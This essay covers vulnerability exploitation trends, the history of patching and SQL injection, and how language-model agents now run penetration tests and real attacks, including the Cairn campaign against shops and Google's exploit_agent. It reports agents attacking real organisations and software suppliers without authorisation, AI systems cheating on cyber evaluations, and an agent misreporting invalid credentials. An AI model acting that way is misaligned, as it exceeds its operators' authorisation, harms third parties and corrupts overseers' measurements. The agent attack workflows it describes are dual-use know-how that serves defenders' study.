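Most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 has come from known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found that attackers used an average of 18 new flaws a month between January and August, up from 10.5 in 2025 (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. The remainder, known flaws, rose from about 2.5 to seven, accounting for roughly 60 per cent of the total increase. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. But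 zero-days jumped to 22 in August, so the balance may be changing.

One of the known flaws was in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more followed within a week. Even if owners had patched half of the remaining systems every 18 or 19 days, about 86 per cent would still have been unpatched on the fourth day.

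### More findings, same repair crew

A better scanner doesn't by itself increase a company's capacity for repairs. In 2019 the research firm Cyentia Institute and the security company Kenna Security found that a typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month, and that large companies did little better than small ones.

Suppose a company learns of 50 new flaws a month and fixes a tenth of those on its list each month. The list settles at 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. If the company then buys a better scanner that reports 100 flaws a month, but its staff can still fix only 50, the list grows by 50 every month.

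The company is no less safe than before, because the flaws already existed and its staff can now choose to fix the worst ones first. But the new scanner makes the company safer only if they choose well. Otherwise they may spend the month on 50 harmless flaws and leave a dangerous one unfixed.

Software makers have the same problem when outsiders send them more reports than they can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that warnings about flaws are multiplying while teams get no faster at fixing them, and that such backlogs forced cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, to close its bug bounty.

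Owners and researchers also published more than twice as many flaws in August 2026 (10,740) as in January (5,045). Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google rated only 3 per cent of them as high-risk. By late September the year's total had passed 67,000, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, while attackers had used 141 of the year's flaws by the end of August. That is roughly one in 500, although the periods differ slightly and some attacks go unnoticed. An owner who knew which flaws attackers were using could safely leave most of the others for later.

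### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021 to tell owners which flaws attackers were already using. Each entry has a CVE number, the public identifier for a flaw in a particular product. Civilian federal agencies had to fix every listed flaw by CISA's deadline, which was usually 14 to 21 days away (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Other organisations can use the list but don't have to.

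On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced these deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can the public reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The shortest deadline is three days, including weekends. It applies, for example, when attackers are already using a flaw in a public system and can either automate the attack or take complete control. Satter (2026) explains in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies unable to patch in time may switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. Other flaws get 14 or 60 days, and the least dangerous can wait for the system's next upgrade.

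Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case (Mascellino, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, 2026). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making similar rules mandatory on the same date (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies were already working to very short deadlines in the autumn. After attackers began using critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, Federal News Network reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches (*CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026).

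The three-day deadline is close to the model's two and a half days, but it is much stricter because it applies to every system, while the model's figure is the time by which half should be fixed. It's too early to tell whether agencies will meet it. CISA has lost staff and money, and a security executive quoted by Mascellino asked who would make sure agencies really assess their risks and don't just tick a box, which was also the complaint in Congress about the card standard.

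The catalogue has two gaps that deadlines cannot fix. A flaw is added only after attackers have used it, so the first victims get no help. The catalogue also lists only flaws with CVE numbers, and a flaw in a single website's own code doesn't get one, so the flaws in Heartland's web form and TalkTalk's old pages could not have been listed.

### MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product made by Progress Software and dating from 2002, prompted the 2024 alert on SQL injection from CISA and the FBI. Companies and public bodies used it to exchange large or confidential files, such as payrolls and medical records, so many of its servers could be reached from the internet and held data worth stealing.

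On 27 May 2023, the Saturday of a US holiday weekend, criminals began breaking into MOVEit servers through a SQL injection flaw in the product's web interface, which they could exploit without an account. They installed a small program, disguised as one of MOVEit's own pages, that let them list and download the stored files. In some cases they took data within minutes.

Progress announced the flaw and released a patch on 31 May. The time to exploit, by Mandiant's definition, was minus four days. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 2 June and gave agencies until 23 June to fix it. A few days after the listing, an extortion group called CL0P said it was responsible for the attacks. Such groups often encrypt their victims' files, but CL0P instead threatened to publish them unless the victims paid.

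The investigation firm Kroll found traces in old server logs suggesting that the group had been testing ways to exploit MOVEit since July 2021, almost two years before the attack. The group seems to have waited until it could steal from many customers at once, before anyone could react.

The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and over 90 million people affected by the attacks on MOVEit software. Many of the organisations had never installed it. The BBC and British Airways had staff records stolen because their payroll supplier, Zellis, used MOVEit, so scanning their own networks could not have revealed the problem.

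A scan by Zellis would not have helped much either. Scanners such as Nessus had no check for the flaw before 31 May, because nobody outside the group was known to have found it. A web application scanner would probably have missed it too, because reaching it required several steps that a crawler would be unlikely to take in the right order. Even if a customer had found the flaw, only Progress could properly repair the product. Progress had outsiders review its code after the attack, and within about two weeks it had patched further SQL injection flaws. A similar review a year earlier might have found the first one.

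After 31 May, a fast repair still kept out later intruders, but it did not recover files already stolen or remove the program the attackers had left behind. CISA's new rules therefore also require agencies to look for signs of an earlier break-in when they patch the most dangerous flaws.

Attackers have repeated the pattern since. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign under the CL0P name against users of Oracle's business software. The campaign began by 9 August 2025, again weeks before there was a patch.

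### Removing the cause

A patch for MOVEit fixed one flaw in one product. If every database query in MOVEit had used parameters, the flaw would not have existed, and there would have been nothing for scanners to find, customers to patch or CISA to warn about.

If flaws appear at a steady rate, the number open at any time is the number that appear each year times the average number of years each one lasts. Suppose 100 injection flaws a year appear across a large group of websites and last three years on average, so 300 are open. If the owners scan and patch twice as fast, the number falls to 150, but it stays there only as long as they keep up the effort. If a framework prevents 90 per cent of new flaws, the number eventually falls to 30, even if the owners work no faster.

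The main difficulty is that a new framework does not rewrite old programs, so the 300 existing flaws remain until somebody fixes them or retires the programs. Scanning therefore does more good at first than a new framework, because an owner can scan an old site this week, while moving it to a modern framework may take a year and introduce new errors.

Web browsers are an encouraging example from outside databases. Their makers spent years adding barriers that limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. In 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues, browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days that Google tracked, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. The researchers think the barriers are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding and that some attacks may go unseen.

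### Did SQL injection decline?

OWASP's rankings are only limited evidence that finding flaws faster led to fixing them faster, because they show how common or serious one type of flaw is relative to others. Injection ranked first in the 2010, 2013 and 2017 lists, then fell to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, even though OWASP widened the category in 2021 to include cross-site scripting. But it could have fallen simply because other types of flaw got worse.

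The public list of CVE numbers gives actual counts, which look less encouraging. In 2008, the year of the mass injections, SQL injection accounted for roughly 1,100 flaws, about a fifth of that year's entries. The number dropped to a few hundred a year in the first half of the 2010s. In 2023 it was about 2,200, twice the 2008 count, but only around 7 per cent of entries, because the yearly total had grown from under 6,000 to about 29,000.

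The list counts the flaws people report, and far more people now look for them, often in small plug-ins and hobby projects that nobody would have examined in 2008. The web therefore did not necessarily have twice as many injection flaws in 2023. A few suppliers can also distort the totals, as Greig notes of the figures for 2026, and custom websites hardly appear in the list. A new website is probably much less likely to have an injection flaw than one built in 2008, but the number of flaws in software still in use may not have fallen much.

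Scanners spread during the same years as parameterised queries and safer frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to scanners. Scanners are also good at spotting insecure settings, such as a default password or a page that reveals too much about the server, but frameworks prevent only some of these. Insecure settings rose from fifth place in OWASP's 2021 list to second in 2025, overtaking injection. This suggests that frameworks did more than scanners to reduce injection, although the comparison is not conclusive because applications now have many more settings to get wrong.

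The remaining flaws also fit this explanation. NVISO remarked that modern frameworks protect new code. But Charrier and colleagues report that in 2025 SQL and command injection were still common among the zero-days in internet-facing business equipment, and call them a "rudimentary" way in. Owners could have scanned old code as easily as new code, so if scanners had caused most of the improvement, old code should have improved about as much as new code.

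Scanners still probably deserve some credit. A long list of injection flaws gives a company good reason to change how it writes its queries, and the card industry's scans gave many shops their first such list. Scanners were also almost the only automated help for sites that nobody was going to rebuild. A new framework would not have changed Heartland's old form or the pages that TalkTalk had inherited, and no vendor was going to patch them. Somebody at each company had to learn they existed, then rewrite the queries or take the pages down.

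## What language-model agents add to a scanner

Language-model agents extend scanners mainly by doing the work that a human tester used to do between one tool and the next, such as interpreting the output and choosing what to try. The user only has to give the agent a goal, such as getting into a particular server.

### The loop

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, built a simple agent of this kind to compare language models. They gave it the network scanner Nmap, a program called WhatWeb that identifies the software behind a website, and Metasploit. The opening instructions told the model that it was an experienced penetration tester with permission to attack, gave it the target's network address and asked it to take control of the machine. From there the agent worked in a loop:

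1. The model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and writes a plan.
2. It writes out the next action, which the harness turns into a call to one of the tools.
3. The harness runs the tool and returns the output, including any error messages.
4. The model reads the output and revises the plan, then chooses another action or reports that it has finished.

A scanner lists flaws and leaves its user to exploit them, whereas a language-model agent can also attempt the exploit. Suppose Nmap reports four services on a machine. The model may identify one as a version with a known flaw and search Metasploit for a module that exploits it. If the module fails because a setting is wrong, the model receives the error message and can correct the setting or try another service.

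A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and security tools produce a lot of it. The harness therefore kept the last three rounds in full and had the model summarise the earlier ones. If a summary leaves out a detail the agent needs later, the agent has to discover it again.

### sqlmap and Metasploit as components

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three kinds of agent could exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications. One was a team in which a supervising model directed specialists, including a SQL injection specialist with access to sqlmap. In a billing system, the specialist ran sqlmap, which found an injectable field. The supervisor then told the specialist to write its own attack without sqlmap. Twelve attempts failed before the specialist went back to sqlmap, copied the database and found the table that the test required.

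The agent chose sqlmap and recognised the right table, but sqlmap found the flaw and extracted the data, and a person who knew the tool would have finished sooner. When the team had no description of the flaw, 68 per cent of its successful exploits involved reading a database, compared with none for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to sqlmap. They also list misuse of tools as a common reason for failure. A third agent tried sqlmap on most of the 40 flaws, though many had nothing to do with SQL.

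Tools can also make up for gaps in a model's knowledge. The training data for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ended in January 2025, but in Luo's test the model exploited a flaw that became public that April. The agent had no web access, but Metasploit included a module for the flaw, and the model matched it to what the scan had found. An agent that relies on such modules depends on the people who write them, as Metasploit's human users do.

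### The first experiments, 2024 and 2025

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested agents on 15 flaws in websites they had built for the purpose. They gave each agent a browser, a command line and six public documents about web hacking, but did not tell it which flaw to look for. With GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws within five tries of up to ten minutes each. With the older GPT-3.5 it exploited one, and with eight open-weight models it exploited none. Without the documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3.5.

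GPT-4 succeeded in 42.7 per cent of single tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, GPT-4 would have exploited about 94 per cent of the flaws (1 − 0.573⁵) within five tries. It actually exploited 73 per cent, because it found some flaws easy and failed every time on four others. Repeating an attempt therefore helps when the agent was unlucky, but much less when the flaw is too hard for the model.

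Two months later the same group called such sites "toy" targets and moved on to real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 known flaws, some in web applications and others in programming packages and server software. The group's agent needed only 91 lines of code. Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them, or 87 per cent, within five tries. Nine other models, ZAP and Metasploit exploited none.

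The comparison with ZAP and Metasploit is much weaker than those scores suggest. The agent had a description of each flaw, which these tools can't use, and several of the flaws were in software that neither tool could test. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, so on roughly equal terms the agent exploited one and the tools none. The agent could also search the web, where it may have found other people's accounts of the flaws.

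The descriptions mattered because they told the agent where to look and what to do there. Without them, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, by 2024, an agent could often turn a published description into a working attack, but it doesn't show that agents beat scanners. The ability to exploit published flaws is still worrying because many owners take weeks to patch a flaw after it becomes public.

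*CVE-Bench* was a harder test. Its agents used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and had five tries of up to 30 steps per flaw. The best success rates were 13 per cent without a description of the flaw and 25 per cent with one. Luo and colleagues object that even the version without a description gave agents too much help, because it told them which port to attack and sometimes what format the application expected, which an intruder would have to find out.

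### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo and colleagues tried to remove this help by giving the agent only network addresses. They took 30 known flaws that let an intruder run commands on a server, and built ten servers with each one. Half the servers also ran one service with no known flaw, and the other half ran three. The agent had three tries at each server, each limited to about 40 steps or 40 minutes.

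On the simpler servers, success rates ranged from 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, to 69.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The additional services lowered the average across all 19 models only slightly, from about 39 to 36 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, got into 53 per cent of the simpler servers, whereas every open-weight model in Fang's experiments the year before last had scored zero.

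The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws. All the flaws were public and in standard software, which is where scanners like Nessus work best. Running Nessus on the same servers would have helped to separate what the model contributed from what can be done with any up-to-date list of flaws. The strongest models struggled mainly because their tools lacked something the attack needed or because the models used them badly.

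The servers also had nobody defending them. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) notes that a real network may have monitoring, limits on how fast a visitor can send requests, and staff who respond to an attack. The success rate on these servers, which all contained a flaw, does not measure the chance of breaking into a company.

### Zero Energy

The models in Luo's test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

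By December AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its designers planned it around likely threats, had its security reviewed and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

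Earlier tests mostly measured whether an agent could find a flaw that the researchers already knew about. On Zero Energy, the models had to discover a route that nobody had prepared. A list of known flaws would not have been enough, and AISI found that both models did original security research.

But conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All the runs were on one network, so they are better evidence of consistency there than of how many other networks the models could enter.

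Results were less uniform in tests that the security company Irregular ran on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that challenges people find harder are not always harder for the model.

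Results like these go out of date quickly. AISI also measures how long human experts would need for the security tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this task length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since exceeded that trend.

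### What an attempt costs

| Test | Targets | Best result | Cost | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, February 2024 | 15 flaws on purpose-built sites | 73% in five tries | $9.81 per site, counting failures | None |
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | 15 known flaws in real software | 87% with a description, 7% without, in five tries | $3.52 per try | None |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 40 critical web flaws | 25% with a description, 13% without, in five tries | $0.60 to $1.70 per try | None |
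| Luo and colleagues, June 2026 | 300 servers with known flaws | 69% in three tries | – | None |
| AISI, December 2026 | One hardened network | 12 of 12 runs | Median $168 per run | None |

The costs cover use of the models but not the time people spent preparing the tests. Five tries at a flaw, at $1.70 each, cost $8.50, so an agent that exploited 13 per cent of the flaws would spend about $65 per success. Zero Energy cost more per run but involved a whole network, and the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

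Agents cost less than people but more than scanners. An attacker with a free scanner pays almost nothing to test one more site. Running an agent once on each of the thousand websites in the earlier example would cost $1,700 at *CVE-Bench*'s highest price and $168,000 at the price of a Zero Energy run. An attacker on a budget would probably scan all the sites first and send an agent only to the promising ones.

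Agents can also get better results with more computing. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changed both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. The earlier tests, which limited agents to 30 or 40 steps, may therefore understate what a patient user could have achieved with the same models.

### Comparisons with human testers

Comparisons of agents with humans are scarcer and less careful than comparisons between models. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues estimated that an expert would need 30 minutes per flaw at $50 an hour, a cost of $25, compared with $8.80 for the agent. The half hour looks optimistic because Zhu's team needed 5 to 24 hours of work to reproduce each flaw, though that included installing the vulnerable application.

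Digital Today reported that in AISI's April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to complete a task that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours. But the task was reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code, and skill at that may not carry over to testing a website.

XBOW, a company that sells a penetration-testing agent, has reported a success rate of 84.62 per cent on its own benchmark, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The figure is hard to compare with results on other benchmarks.

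A better test would resemble Doupé's from 2010, in which scanners and students looked for flaws in the same photo-sharing site. Nobody seems to have published a similar test that compares this year's agents, scanners and human testers on the same websites and counts every flaw each one finds.

Scores on existing tests may also be too high for reasons unrelated to skill. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared two generations of an agent called PentestGPT on the same three targets, and the newer one completed some attacks that the older one did not. But solutions to these targets are public, so the model may have learned from them. The comparison also did not separate the effect of a better model from that of other changes. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

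### Which of the scanners' limits have gone

Language-model agents can carry out attacks that take many steps. On Doupé's site, no scanner could connect a name typed during registration with the damage it did on another page. In 2024, GPT-4 could already use an injection flaw to work out how a database was arranged, find a username and password, and log in with them, even though the site returned no error messages. By late 2026, the best models could chain attacks across a whole company network.

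Agents have also taken over much of the work of reading results. A language model that only reviews a scanner's report may dismiss real flaws, as happened in Sun's test with Burp Suite. An agent can return to the site and confirm a flaw by exploiting it, but a flaw may still be real if the exploit fails. In April 2024, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws without being given their descriptions but exploited only one, so an owner who kept only the proven findings would have discarded four real flaws.

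The evidence on flaws in business logic is thinner. One of the 15 flaws in that experiment let an intruder abuse an online shop by sending requests at the same moment, much like Doupé's reusable coupon. GPT-4 exploited it when given a description. In February, however, it had failed to get around a site's access rules. An agent has an advantage over a scanner in finding such flaws because it can read a page that says "one coupon per customer" and try to use two. Today's models are probably much better at this than GPT-4, but Luo's test contained only known flaws in standard software, and taking over a network requires different skills from finding flaws in business logic.

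Agents remain weak at covering a whole site. Zhu and colleagues found that they often explored too little and tended to concentrate on the login form. In one case AutoGPT had a description of a flaw in a payroll system but got in through an easier one in the login form. The test rightly counted this as a success, since an intruder needs only one way in, but the site's owner would still have had the flaw AutoGPT was told about. Most of these tests measure whether an agent can reach a goal, so they give little idea of what share of a site's flaws it would find.

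Agents are also less predictable than scanners. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that the same agent finds different attacks on the same system in different runs. An attacker can run the agent again. A site owner will find it harder to confirm a repair, because a second run that finds nothing may just have taken another path. Several runs may cover more of the site, but they cost several times as much.

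Little is known yet about how agents cope with active defenders. AISI has said that its ranges have no people defending the network and no penalties for setting off alarms. An agent that tries a dozen things to find one that works may get caught where a careful intruder would not. But real intrusions do not always require a careful intruder's skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says attackers' agents have been exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

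Finally, an agent may attack things its user never meant it to touch. SATAN could also stray onto other people's networks, but it could only scan what it found there, while an agent can choose a new kind of attack as well as a new target. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

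## Language-model agents in attackers' hands

The agents in AISI's test attacked outsiders without anyone's authorisation. Since 2025, attackers have also deliberately used agents to attack companies and public bodies. Within about a year, the known cases went from a campaign that people steered to one whose operator gave the agents a few lines of instructions and left them to work.

### From November 2025 to September 2026

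In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model mostly ran ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its findings, much as scanner users do.

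Six months later Google found that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, the first confirmed case according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing servers through a web page. The Next Web reported that the flaw was a logic error in code that looked correct to traditional scanners. The reusable coupon on Doupé's photo site was also a logic error.

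The group had planned to use the exploit on many victims at once. The Next Web credits Google's discovery with preventing this, but SiliconANGLE reports that the group's own mistakes had probably interfered with the plan. If so, AI helped with the hard part, finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, and the criminals made their mistakes in the rest of the operation.

The cases became more frequent over the summer. In June it emerged that an intruder with little skill had breached 14 companies with AI's help. Attackers had already used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform for security testing with agents, earlier in the year. In late August the security companies CloudSEK and Gambit Security described a member of the Aurora ransomware operation who had used a commercial AI coding assistant while breaking into victims' networks. ComplianceHub judged that a competent human team could have carried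 out every step without AI. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report on break-ins at seven organisations, probably describes the same case. In September, Gambit documented another series of attacks, in which agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

According to CyberInsider, Google's September report included a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details in under six hours. In the earlier model of the "work-averse" attacker, a new tool that took 30 of the available 90 days to write had to be more than one and a half times as productive as the old one. A tool that takes six hours only has to be about 0.3 per cent more productive. The criminal was presumably quick because they knew what they wanted, but even a tool that took five days would only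 have to be about 6 per cent more productive. Attackers with agents therefore have less reason to keep using their old tools.

### Cairn

sqlmap's closest counterpart among agents is Cairn, a free, open-source program that anyone can download. oritera, in *Cairn*, the project's page on GitHub, describes it as "a general-purpose problem-solving engine" and lists penetration testing as one proven use, alongside possible uses such as mathematical proof. The user gives it a starting point, called the origin, and a goal. Agents then look for a path from one to the other.

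*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, explains how this works. Each agent posts its discoveries, called facts, on a blackboard that all the agents on the project can read. An agent uses these facts to decide on its next step, called an intent, and carries it out, which produces more facts. A person can add hints to the blackboard but does not have to.

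Suppose the origin is the address of an online shop and the goal is to run a command on its server. One agent may find out which software the shop runs on and post this to the blackboard. A second reads the post and checks whether that version has a known flaw, while a third follows a different lead. Many paths fail. The blackboard helps with the memory problem in Luo's experiment, where an agent could lose a detail when the model summarised its earlier work.

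Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate penetration tests running on Cairn alongside the criminal intrusions. Satter reports that Cairn's author wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use was not the intention. But the project's own page promotes it for penetration testing, so the author could have foreseen that intruders would use it too. Farmer and Venema, by contrast, said in advance that SATAN would help both attackers and defenders.

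#### How the campaign came to light

Cairn has a control panel that shows each project and its blackboard. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb (2026) read the program's code, ran a copy, and found that it comes without a login. If an operator puts the panel on the internet without adding protection, anyone can see it.

In its September investigation, Gambit recovered an attacker's server with Cairn and two other agent programs on it. This gave Fagerland the idea of searching the internet for open panels. From about 2 October he found more than 20 that were probably malicious, and for roughly two weeks he could watch the operators' agents at work. One panel gave full access to the server where the attacker kept stolen data.

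Fourteen of the panels seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group. Its campaign began on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, apparently to get lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. *Inside Cairn* counts more than 1,100 attack projects on the 14 panels. Satter, whose figures run to mid-October, reports attempts on more than 1,200 sites and break-ins at more than 100 companies.

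The operator's instructions on how to attack were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, but choosing the targets took more preparation. The task descriptions referred to real shops with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and an automated browser had checked that each would accept an order. As with the mass-injection program of 2008, a large part of the attacker's advantage came from a good list of target websites, though this list was far shorter and more selective.

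Successful break-ins took about 23 hours on average. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related machines and found a control panel. No conventional scanner would have changed targets this way. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported using a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Satter that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond novices who run other people's programs.

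#### What happened to the victims

*Inside Cairn* did not name the companies, but Reuters identified them by reviewing the panels itself. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Deere said it had dealt with the incident and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that a supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other companies did not reply.

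Reuters could not establish how much data the intruders took, if any. A break-in at a product support site is much less serious than one at a payment system, and the count of 100 includes both. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) gives the number of organisations hacked as over 100 in its headline but as "hundreds" in its summary, which is correct only for the number of attempts.

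Other people were using Cairn too, and Arghire counts at least three attackers. One attacker Fagerland watched stole a large amount of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland saw no obvious sign of state-backed groups, but noted that such groups probably know how to secure a panel. A month later, Google reported that an attacker had used Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Both spies and criminals are interested in aerospace companies, so this attacker could have been either.

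The attackers also unintentionally put their victims at risk from anyone else who found the panels. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that the panels displayed hundreds of passwords and access keys, and that an automated check found 11 per cent of them valid. Other people could have used these. Clients of the legitimate testers who had left their panels open faced the same risk. CERT had told administrators in 1995 to hide SATAN's results from other users for this reason.

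### What each break-in cost

Fagerland estimated that the Chinese-speaking operator's campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. That is about $4 for each of the 1,200 attempts, or $50 for each of the 100 successes. The agents seemed to use a mix of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

These figures are rough estimates. Fagerland could not see how many tokens the agents had used. According to Radar Digital, NorForge estimated an average cost of about $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10 per cent, which together give the $50 figure. It acknowledged considerable uncertainty in both estimates, partly because operators defined success differently.

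The $5 figure may be too low. Even the quickest run on Zero Energy, which took a little over five hours, cost about $50. A shop is an easier target than a hardened network, and DeepSeek's models are cheap, but a few dollars would still be remarkably little for 23 hours of work by several agents. If the true cost were five times higher and only half the claimed break-ins were real, each success would have cost $500.

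The operator may also have paid less than list price. Unit 42's *Token Jacking* describes a growing number of cases in which criminals steal access keys and leave the developers who own them with the bill. Nobody has shown that this happened with Cairn. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the servers, the work of compiling the list of shops and the operator's own time.

Whether an attack is worth making depends on the cost of an attempt *c*, the chance of success *p* and the value of a successful break-in to the attacker *v*. It pays if

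*p* × *v* > *c*.

At $4.17 per attempt and one success in 12 attempts, a break-in has to be worth more than $50 to be profitable, or more than $500 at the pessimistic figures above. Access to a busy shop's payment page could be worth either amount to a card thief, but access to a local club's website would be worth less. This may explain why the operator chose shops with a lot of traffic. The 2008 attackers didn't need to be selective, because attacking one more site cost them almost nothing.

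The saving in labour is clearer than the saving in money. A hundred successful break-ins at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. If the failed attempts took as long, the agents would have worked for about 27,600 hours in the campaign's first three weeks, with about 55 projects running at any moment, or four on each panel. Some of those hours were probably spent waiting, and a skilled person might have needed far fewer, but no single person could have pursued 55 targets at once.

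Still, 1,200 sites is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of pages affected in 2008. But Cairn's agents examined each site separately and adapted to what they found, so they got into companies where a fixed program would have failed. An attacker with access to both has good reason to use a fixed program on the many easy sites and agents on the few that are worth more.

### Google's exploit_agent

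On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack program, exploit_agent, that chose which flaws to exploit. Google had found it on an exposed server. The program continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so the comparison shows roughly where the flaw was. When its models identified a likely flaw, they wrote an exploit, and the program ran it against real sites without human approval.

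The same server held data from victims. Riley reports that it also held scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a server) and removing other attackers' web shells. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Comments in the files were in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking author or user but doesn't identify them.

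Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind in use. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said this was the first attacker Google had identified that used language models to automate the whole sequence of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in. That claim needs qualifying, because Fagerland had reported unsupervised break-ins with Cairn four weeks before. Cairn's operator still named each shop and set the goal, whereas with exploit_agent the release of a patch was enough to start an attack.

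People have long studied patches to find the flaws they fix, but exploit_agent makes this routine. Google thinks attackers may be able to use language models more efficiently on known flaws than on zero-days, because a patch limits the code the model has to examine.

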